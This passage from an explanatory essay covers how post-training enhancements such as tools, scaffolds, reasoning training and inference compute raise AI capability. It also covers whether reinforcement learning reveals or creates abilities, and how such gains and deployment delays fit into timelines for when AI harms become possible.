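All the models should be compute-optimal, meaning their developers chose the mix of model size and data that gives the best performance for the training compute used. If the larger model's mix was not optimal, C′ will be too high.

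Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that was pre-trained with about 1.5×10^22 FLOP, then fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, although GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1×10^23 FLOP to train, about 20 times as much. A model without tools would have needed even more computation than GPT-3 to match Toolformer on these tests, so the gain was equivalent to increasing pre-training computation more than 20-fold.

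Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as pre-training. Fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this comes to roughly 10^19 FLOP.

The gain varied a lot between tests. On general question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with 7 times as much computation. On translation, it showed no significant improvement, even though it had a translation tool.

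### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on three kinds of test | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | over 9 on many tests | none | up to 10 times |
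| Scaffold | LATS | over 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | Verification | over 26 on school mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Self-written puzzles | over 22 on programming | about 0.04% | unchanged |

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows the model a few worked solutions, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On some mathematics tests, this prompting improved the performance of the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did.

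LATS is a scaffold that has the model try several actions, rate them, reflect on failures and return to the most promising attempt. GPT-3.5 with LATS did better on a set of programming problems than GPT-4 did with a basic prompt, even though GPT-4 had probably taken about 10 times as much computation to train.

In verification, a model writes 100 solutions to a problem. A second copy, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, picks the best. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did better than a 175-billion-parameter model without one.

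In the data example, models wrote their own programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter filtered out the wrong solutions, and researchers fine-tuned the models on the rest. The smallest model in the family then outperformed the largest, but the comparison favored the smallest model because the largest had not been fine-tuned for programming.

Most gains in the survey are above 5, and some are above 20. The cost is usually under 1%, but one project that fine-tuned PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific papers spent about 10%. Larger gains tended to cost more, either to fine-tune or to run.

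If an ordinary answer costs a cent, a verified one costs two dollars. This 200-fold increase matters much less to someone who needs one dangerous answer than to a company that serves millions of people.

### Why a gain of 20 is not a model 20 times larger

More pre-training tends to improve a model at most things, whereas a calculator improves it only at arithmetic. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on certain tests, but nobody would expect it to write a better essay. Compute-optimal training splits a bigger budget about evenly between model size and data, so a model that really had 20 times the training computation would have about 4.5 times as many parameters and learn from about 4.5 times as much text.

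A large gain can also mean that extra training does little to raise scores on the test. If a model's score rises by s points with each tenfold increase in training computation, an enhancement that adds d points has a gain of 10^(d/s). An enhancement that adds 10 points therefore has a gain of about 3 if s is 20, but 100 if s is 5. If a bare model can't do the task at all, as with most tasks that require acting on a computer, no amount of training computation would match the enhancement, so the ratio is meaningless.

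This formula produces some of the most extreme figures in the survey. On the HotpotQA test, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier scaffold. GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with about 10 times the computation, so the estimated gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400, based on a line through two points. A similar calculation for the PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific papers gives a gain of 1,700 on a hard mathematics test, and 1.2 million when the model also answers each question many times and submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some of these estimates look implausibly high.

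Davidson and colleagues took their data from the papers that introduced the techniques rather than running their own experiments. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their methods do best, which inflates the gains. Many of the figures are also lower bounds, which understate the gains. The Toolformer figure is less reliable still because it compares Toolformer with GPT-3, which differed in design and training data as well as in computation.

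The estimated gain from chain of thought depends heavily on the comparison model. The largest PaLM was undertrained for its size, so the smaller ones looked better against it than they should have. When the comparison used better-trained models, the gain was only about 1.5 on several tasks, according to *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, 2024), a write-up for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI.

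Gains also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies pre-training, replaces the single ratio with a function, f(C), where a new method needs only C/f(C) FLOP to match what the old one achieves with C. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of such research, gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over an older design was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3×10^16. Post-training enhancements may behave similarly, since chain of thought usually helps large models more than small ones. A gain measured on a model of Toolformer's size is therefore a poor guide to the same technique's effect on a leading model today.

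### Reasoning models

The survey ends in 2023, and developers have since built several of these techniques into their products. A reasoning model already writes out its steps, so a user who asks it to think step by step shouldn't expect a ninefold gain. For recent models, it is more useful to ask how much capability reasoning itself added.

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much pre-training computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It used a curve, fitted to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models, that showed how test performance rose with pre-training computation. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much computation. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, the multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with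 a central estimate of about 10.

The additional training for reasoning models probably took more compute than the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, which is still small for a tenfold gain but could be far more than 1%. Reasoning models also take more compute to run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking switched on. Comparing it with thinking on and off suggests that the additional training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each multiplied effective compute by roughly 3.

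These estimates depend on guesses about which earlier model each reasoning model was built from. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and that OpenAI's o3 was built from GPT-4o, though o3 may well have been built from GPT-4.1. If a reasoning model started from a better base than assumed, some of the gain attributed to reasoning training came from the base.

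The improvement from reasoning was much broader than Toolformer's. Only about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models showed essentially no gain. Reasoning did little to help models guess where a photograph was taken or write fiction. It helped most in mathematics and other subjects where a computer can check the answer. These subjects are common in benchmarks, so the average benefit in ordinary work is probably smaller.

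### Agents

Researchers who study agents mostly report percentage points instead of compute-equivalent gains, because a bare model can't do the tasks. Many of them use SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results for the same models in different scaffolds. GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of the problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 33.6% and 53.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20-point range is nearly as large as the 24 points gained by replacing it with the later Opus 4 in the same scaffold.

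Scaffolds seem to make less difference for stronger models. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% across three scaffolds, and some of that range comes from the difference between the two models. *Harness Engineering* (2026) notes that a deliberately minimal scaffold reached about 74% with a leading model. It suggests, as an untested guess, that each addition to a scaffold helps less than the one before. Elaborate scaffolds may now add little on this kind of task, although a model that already solves three-quarters of a test also has less room to improve.

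*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and file reading. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not show this pattern. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, by 28 percentage points, more than for any other model. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points.

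The 28-point figure leaves out runs that a software fault may have spoiled. Counting the failed runs as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so part of the difference may come from the tool. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money, and a scaffold that makes a model plan probably helps more when the model isn't reasoning on its own. The experiment still shows that a strong model can do much worse in one common set-up than in another, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a single safety test.

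A better average score can hide differences in what a model can do. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds for GPT-4o on 300 software problems and found only 52 that all five solved. The best scaffold missed 37 problems that at least one of the others solved. Some of this is luck, since the same scaffold will solve slightly different problems on a second run. But a tester who used only the best scaffold would have concluded that GPT-4o could not solve those 37 problems.

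Fine-tuning and scaffolds can also fail to improve performance. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned to work as an agent on SWE-bench problems. On a different programming task, the model scored about 67 without a scaffold, no better than before fine-tuning. It scored 40 in a scaffold that allowed ten steps and 64 when allowed 75 steps.

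The commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* who thought the elicitation gap had shrunk or held steady also proposed a rough upper limit on it, which assumes that better elicitation would make a model do as well on messy tasks as it already does on the checkable tasks that developers train it on. This seems sensible, but it doesn't limit the enhancement gap, because a new technique could raise performance on the checkable tasks too.

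### Attempts at a yearly rate

The figure forecasters most often use for how fast these gains accumulate has almost no published support. In a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied 4.2 for training computation by 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training enhancements. The company gave references for the first two figures but labelled the third an "informal estimate".

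In the same policy, Anthropic admits it has no metric for the effect of these improvements, so it measured them in calendar time and considered a new assessment due once six months' worth had accumulated.

The factor of 3 nevertheless affected one of the policy's capability thresholds. Anthropic defined a dramatic acceleration of AI research as two years of normal progress in one, so it squared 35 to get roughly 1,000. If enhancements had contributed a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3, the same calculation would have given about 310, and a factor of 6 would have given about 5,000. Anthropic has since replaced this version of the policy.

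MacAskill and Moorhouse repeat the threefold figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They multiply it by their own figures for training computation and algorithms, and conclude that the best models improve as if training computation were growing more than 30-fold a year. Without the threefold figure, the result is about 13-fold. They call the estimate informal and note that nearly all the enhancements in the 2023 survey date from 2022 and 2023, a short history to extrapolate from.

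Lifland and colleagues at least show their working. They marked down each published gain to a guess at its value on an average task. Then, within each of the five types, they guessed how much each new technique added to the earlier ones. By late 2023 the running totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. They combined the five with a formula that counts the largest in full and discounts the others progressively:

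total gain = 169 × 161^M × 45^(M²) × 44^(M³) × 16^(M⁴)

If M is 1, the gains multiply to a total of about 860 million, and if M is 0, only the largest gain counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, mostly by judgement, which gives a total of about 45,000. They consider values from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, which give totals from about 1,200 to 2.4 million. The yearly rate is tenfold at 0.6 and runs from about 4-fold to 40-fold across that range.

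Even the middle total is hard to believe. GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, yet Lifland and colleagues think it is practically impossible for enhancements to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They ask readers not to take the yearly rate too seriously. They recommend that future work track performance directly, because the compute-equivalent gain becomes harder to interpret over longer periods.

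Other estimates cover all software progress, including better algorithms and data for pre-training. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of tenfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its higher figure on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training computation. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a post on LessWrong, gives Lifland's best guess of about 6.3-fold a year.

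| Source | What it covers | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Post-training | 3 times | Informal estimate, no reasoning given |
| Lifland and colleagues | Post-training | 10 times (4 to 40) | Published gains, combined by judgement |
| *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* | All software | 6.3 times | One forecaster's best guess |
| Epoch AI | All software | 10 times (2 to 50) | Judgement after a review of studies |
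| MIRI | All software | 60 times | Trend lines, weighted by judgement |

Dividing Epoch AI's tenfold estimate by the rate of progress in training algorithms gives a post-training rate too uncertain to confirm Anthropic's figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of progress in training algorithms, all between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year. Dividing tenfold by 3 gives a little over 3, in line with Anthropic's figure, but Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, so the same division gives anything from no gain to about 17-fold. Epoch AI also warns that developers publish too little about the computation they spend on post-training for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

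A steady yearly rate may not describe these gains well. Reasoning brought roughly a tenfold gain on some tests within months. The yearly rate is tenfold if a gain of that size comes every year, but just over twofold if it comes once in three years. In the second case, a model could pass its safety tests for two years before a new technique made those tests out of date.

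## Where the added capability comes from

Much of the gain in reasoning models comes from a change in what developers reward during post-training. For earlier models, they mostly rewarded answers that people preferred. In mathematics, programming and some other subjects, a program can instead check whether an answer is right. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1.

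### Training on problems a computer can check

A widely used algorithm called GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same problem, say eight. A program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

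Reinforcement learning changes how a model answers without showing it how to reason. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO. On competition mathematics, its answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,500, and the word "Wait" appeared 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3.

If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model learns nothing from the problems that most need new ways of reasoning.

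Until about September 2024, pre-training most language models took 100 times as much computation as post-training them, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The new techniques made tripling post-training computation at least as useful as tripling pre-training computation. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

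Epoch AI thinks this is why GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding while probably using less training computation. OpenAI could have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5, but experiments on a larger model need more time and chips. Suitable training data was also limited, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors, so it scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could. The comparison of training computation covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on all research computation rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5.

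Reinforcement learning soon took up a much larger share of training computation. Toby Ord suggests in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that it added about 1% to the training computation of the first reasoning models. By July 2025, according to xAI's own chart, Grok 4 used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. When the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training computation by 5.5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training computation than GPT-4.5 for much the same reason.

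### Revealed or created?

Researchers disagree about whether this training reveals abilities that the base model already has or creates new ones. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* takes the first view and compares post-training to a Formula 1 season. Teams begin the year with a new chassis and engine, and the best teams gain more from months of adjustments than from the next year's chassis. The article's best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems, which seem too few to teach mathematics from scratch, can beat fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions. But the article accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

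The usual test is to give the base model many tries at a problem that the trained model can solve. If one of those tries succeeds, the training made a rare success common and did not create it. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance of success on each try, p, is 2%, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 tries and 99.4% in 256. Researchers don't know p, so they run n tries, count the successes, c, and estimate the chance of at least one success in k tries as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, if two of ten tries succeed, the estimate for three tries is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

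Training can improve a model's results on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many tries. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any given try, and training turns it into a model that always solves six and never solves the other four. On one try at each problem, the trained model solves six and the base model solves one on average, but with enough tries the base model will probably solve all ten.

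| Tries per problem | Base model: expected share solved | Trained model: share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
| 16 | 81% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at the ninth try. Yue and co-authors reported this pattern in 2025, according to Qu's (2026) review of the debate in *Primitives and Paths*. Their trained models were far ahead on a single try, but the base models often caught up given enough tries.

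### The evidence for revealing

Some engineers have based spending decisions on this test. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team whose base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 tries, while the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems the base model had failed, so the team cancelled a longer training run. Thirty problems are a small sample, and the team did not test the recipes for prolonged training that, according to their inventors, do expand a model's abilities.

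*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) also looked for the change inside the model. It found 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Even before that training, the model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 tries, and 23.5% of its single tries succeeded.

In another small model, Du and colleagues found that training mainly strengthened internal features linked to layout, such as the breaks between steps and the markers around the final answer. Adding those features to the original model, without training it, recovered about 80% of the gain. Much of the apparent improvement came from putting answers where the grading program could find them. But when they continued training for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even when they ignored formatting.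 They consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning. They may be right, although a higher success rate doesn't prove that the original model couldn't have solved the newly solved problems.

Zhang and colleagues found that the trained model's advantage came from a small number of choices. They ran the base and trained models side by side and used the trained model's next word, or part of a word, only where the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the text. The mixture solved 18.4% of the competition problems on one try, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

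The base model could do nearly all of the writing, but the trained model still had to write the parts that mattered. Making the base model give its most likely answers more often did not produce the gain on these problems. That result doesn't fit the simplest version of the revealing view, in which training only makes the model's most likely answers even more likely.

Base models can also solve tasks that require tools, even though pre-training data contains few examples of such work. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave base models a simple scaffold and up to 128 tries at such tasks. In a simulated online shop, the base version of Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, solved over 85% of the tasks at least once, while the post-trained version solved 56%. Post-training raised the share of tasks that the model solved every time from zero to 26%, but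 also raised the share that it never solved from 12% to 44%. In 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the base model benefited more from extra tries. The researchers switched off the post-trained models' reasoning modes for the main comparison, so it may understate what those models could do.

### The evidence for creating

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what the model has seen. Yuan and co-authors taught models two functions, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Qu reports that the models then learned the combination through reinforcement learning and could transfer it to new settings.

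In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a system of rules for rewriting strings of letters and trained a small model on single steps. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for reaching the right final letter. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 problems at the two hardest levels, with 1,024 tries per problem. Afterward, it could reliably solve problems at those levels within 16 tries, because it had learned shortcuts that combined several rules into one valid step.

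The result also held for a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits. It solved 57 of 160 hard problems within 16 tries, whereas its starting version rarely solved any in 1,024 tries. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that its training had never required.

The hard problems in these experiments were hard because the ordinary step-by-step solution did not fit within the length limit. With more room, the original model might have solved some of them. The shortcuts were new, but they may have only shortened the solutions to problems the model could already have solved at greater length.

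The test can also overstate a base model's ability by counting lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Researchers can check for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers, but many published results are based only on the final number.

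Qu argues that the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. If that model sometimes produces a complete solution, training makes that solution more frequent. If it has every component skill but never combines them, training may teach it to combine them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning as building new chains of reasoning from simpler skills. If the model lacks the component skills, it first needs other training to supply them.

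In Qu's experiments on three small models, some models could reliably perform every step but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. Showing them a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps fixed this. Qu's account fits most of the results on both sides, and it suggests that a developer can create an ability by teaching the model just enough to succeed occasionally and then applying reinforcement learning.

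### Computation at the time of use

Some added capability requires no further training. A user can let a model reason for longer, have it answer many times and choose the best answer, or divide the work among several copies. Generating many answers is most useful when there is a way to identify the right one. Teams of agents help with long jobs because each agent keeps track of less text. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Anthropic's multi-agent research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as a simple chat.

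Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this inference compute with pre-training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under the rule, each tenfold increase in inference compute adds 0.7 to the exponent of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would therefore be equivalent to one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP, which is close to 10^27. The studies behind the rule support multipliers from 0.5 to 1, which would put the result between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

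The rule also assumes that the gains continue that far. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later version of the argument, Ord (2025) notes that the gains often flatten after a few orders of magnitude, and that developers need substantial research to raise the plateau. For example, Abdulsalam and colleagues' untrained model solved 11% of problems with 64 tries and only 17.5% with 16 times as many.

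Reinforcement learning and inference compute work together, but Ord thinks inference compute accounts for most of the benefit. Reinforcement learning improved the first reasoning models somewhat even when their answers stayed the same length. It helped more by letting them make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning.

Ord compares the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning compute using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME problems, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second gain is about half as large, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute would need to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. This is consistent with OpenAI's chart for o3, where the score rose from 26% to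 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold.

Ord estimates that a gain in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. The first million-fold increase at most doubled the cost of training, because so little reinforcement learning was used before it. A second such increase would be impossible in the foreseeable future.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning accounts for much of the gain but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and there are few data points. In other research, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope for reinforcement learning, though at much smaller scale. Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that no amount of inference compute had made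 possible. Ord's ratio is therefore better treated as a rough description of OpenAI's early reasoning models than as a general law.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance also falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds.

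Heavy computation per task mainly limits how widely a model can be used. If a model needs 100 times as much computation per task, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips. For a single question, the extra computation is small compared with training. In Ord's example, a model is trained on 10^13 tokens and normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer. If it uses 10,000 times as much inference on one question, it generates 10^7 tokens, a millionth of the number used in training. This is why some proposals would regulate inference as well as training.

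### What scaffolds can add

A scaffold can give a system abilities that the model inside it lacks. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves this for a simple search problem. Suppose a map has one-way roads between towns, and the model can only tell whether a road leads directly from one town to another. A scaffold can keep a list of the towns it has reached, ask the model about roads leading out of them, and continue until it finds the destination or runs out of towns, so the model never has to plan a route.

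A model without the scaffold would have to work out from the whole map whether a route exists. Gai and colleagues show that a model with a fixed number of layers and only a short chain of reasoning cannot do this for every map, assuming a widely believed conjecture about the limits of such computations. More training examples would not help, because no setting of the weights would work for every map.

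They found a similar gap in practice. A 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 43.6% of a set of competition problems when run in a scaffold that made 85 calls to it. The researchers trained another copy on transcripts of those runs, but its score without the scaffold levelled off at about 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way closed the gap. In a separate arithmetic experiment, a longer chain of reasoning also closed the gap.

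The proof therefore has little bearing on the largest reasoning models, which can write very long chains. It may help explain why scaffolds seem to add less to strong models on some tasks. For smaller models, it means that a scaffold can add capabilities that aren't in the weights, so testers can't expect to find every capability by examining the model without one.

Developers would like to make these gains permanent by training a model on what it can do with extra computation, then repeating the process. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. In each round, DeepMind trained the program to imitate its own play after a long search. The program eventually reached a professional's level without any search, with a rating of 3,055, but its rating with search was 5,185. Ord considers the method a plausible route to rapid progress in language models, though it is far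 from clear that it will work for them.

### AI agents that post-train other models

Post-training has required specialists, which limits who can add abilities to a model. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, examined 1,338 attempts by AI agents to post-train models, each with ten hours on one advanced chip. The agents improved on the base models across all seven benchmarks. But they rarely moved away from their first strategy, changing it between one training run and the next only 2.1% of the time.

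In a more controlled experiment with four chips, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 closed 48.6% of the gap between a small base model and the version its developer had post-trained. That figure is an average, and results varied widely between tasks. On school mathematics the agent raised the score from 11% to 65%, while the developer's version scored 89%. On AIME problems it reached only 3%, compared with 33% for the developer's version. With a library of training advice, a journal of past experiments and a second agent to diagnose problems, it closed 75.1% of the overall gap.

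Even then, the agent accepted all 22 of its adviser's suggestions for improving its current strategy and none of the 21 for switching to another. When a person told it to switch, it could carry out the new strategy, and its score rose by up to 17 points more than if it had continued alone. These agents already reduce the skill needed to apply known techniques to a small open model, but they are much less likely to find a new technique, as Epoch AI's experiments on AI research also suggest.

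### What a test at release can find

If post-training only reveals abilities, testers can in principle find them before release by giving the model enough tries. To have a 95% chance of seeing an ability that appears once in 1,000 tries, testers need about 3,000 tries, and for one that appears once in 100,000, they need about 300,000. That many may be feasible for a cyberattack, where a program can check whether each attempt worked, but not for a laboratory procedure that an expert has to read.

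Oh and colleagues' results suggest that testing only the post-trained version of a model can miss tasks that the base version sometimes completes. This matters most for open models, because anyone who can download the base version can train it differently.

More tries will not reveal an ability that later training creates. Testers could look for the ability's components, as Qu proposes, and treat a model that has all of them as a warning sign. But they would have to know what those components are, and Qu has tried the method only on small models and artificial tasks. Testers could also fine-tune the model themselves to see what it learns, but only with the techniques available at the time.

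## How to put both delays into a risk timeline

A model can pass its tests at release and gain a dangerous ability a year later, and people may then need more years before they can do harm with it. An estimate of when AI becomes dangerous has to include both delays. The simplest way is to date each danger separately:

date of a danger = date of training + time to bring out the capability + time to assemble the complements

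The first serious harm can come at the earliest of these dates, so their average is of little use.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.3×10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Suppose also that a dangerous ability appears at the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP. Nobody knows where that line is for any real danger, so the figure serves only for the arithmetic. If enhancements multiply the model's effective compute by g each year, it reaches the line after t years, where 3×10^25 × g^t = 10^26. This gives:

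t = ln(3.33)/ln(g)

Two dangers depend on this ability, and the delays given here for them are invented. A cyberattack takes another three months, while one group builds its tools and picks a target. A failure of hospitals that rely on AI takes another ten years, while the hospitals install it and their staff lose skills.

| Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | Capability appears after | Cyberattack possible after | Hospital failure possible after |
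|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.0 years | 3.2 years | 13.0 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 years | 1.3 years | 11.1 years |
| 10 times | 0.5 years | 0.8 years | 10.5 years |

Anthropic's informal estimate for post-training enhancements is a factor of three a year, and the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave is a factor of ten. Moving from the slowest rate to the fastest shortens the time to the cyberattack by about three-quarters, but the time to the hospital failure by only a fifth. Studying how fast models improve is therefore more useful for dating cyberattacks, while studying how hospitals buy software is more useful for dating hospital failures. At the middle rate, the two dates average 6.2 years, almost five years after the attack becomes possible.

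The result also depends on where the line is. If the ability appeared at 3×10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26, the middle rate would give 2.1 years instead of 1.1.

Because real estimates are ranges, the first harm is likely to come sooner than the separate estimates suggest. Suppose there are four dangers, each with a 20% chance of arriving within two years. If they are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. A forecaster could therefore think each danger will probably take longer than two years and still expect at least one within two. If all four depend on the same advance and arrive together, the chance is only 20%. Real dangers share some causes, so the chance is probably between the two.

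### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds the two delays, but people can often assemble complements while they wait for the capability. A state weapons programme that already has a laboratory needs no further time. Hospitals that install today's weaker systems are already starting to depend on AI, so part of their ten years may pass before the better model exists. Where people can prepare fully in advance, the total delay is the longer of the two, not their sum.

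The formula also follows one model, while developers keep training new ones. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that pace, a successor to the example model would reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten months, or the equivalent in about four months with better algorithms and enhancements as well. Leading developers will therefore usually encounter a dangerous ability first in a new model. Improvements to the old model matter most to people who can't get the successor, including anyone who has downloaded the old model's weights.

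Assuming smooth growth is also a simplification, because reasoning brought a large gain within months and helped more with mathematics than with fiction. The formula gives only the date when a harm becomes possible. For the harm to occur, someone still has to attempt it or an accident has to happen, and defences may prevent it.

### What productivity figures say about danger

Weak productivity figures are poor evidence that AI is safe, because they mostly reflect dangers and benefits that have long complement delays. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that current models could enable a serious cyberattack, and then productivity turns out to be flat. The analyst would have given flat productivity a 95% probability if the models could not enable such an attack, and 90% if they could. By Bayes' rule, the 30% should fall to 29%.

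Flat productivity is much stronger evidence against dangers such as mass unemployment than against one group using a model to break into a power company. If models could replace most office workers without supervision, output would probably show some effect by now, so the flat figures lower the estimated chance of mass unemployment next year.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the economy changes as soon as AI gains a capability. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026, more than three years early. Todd and most other forecasters had also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Using even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores to date an economic boom would have given a badly wrong answer.

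### What each forecaster is dating

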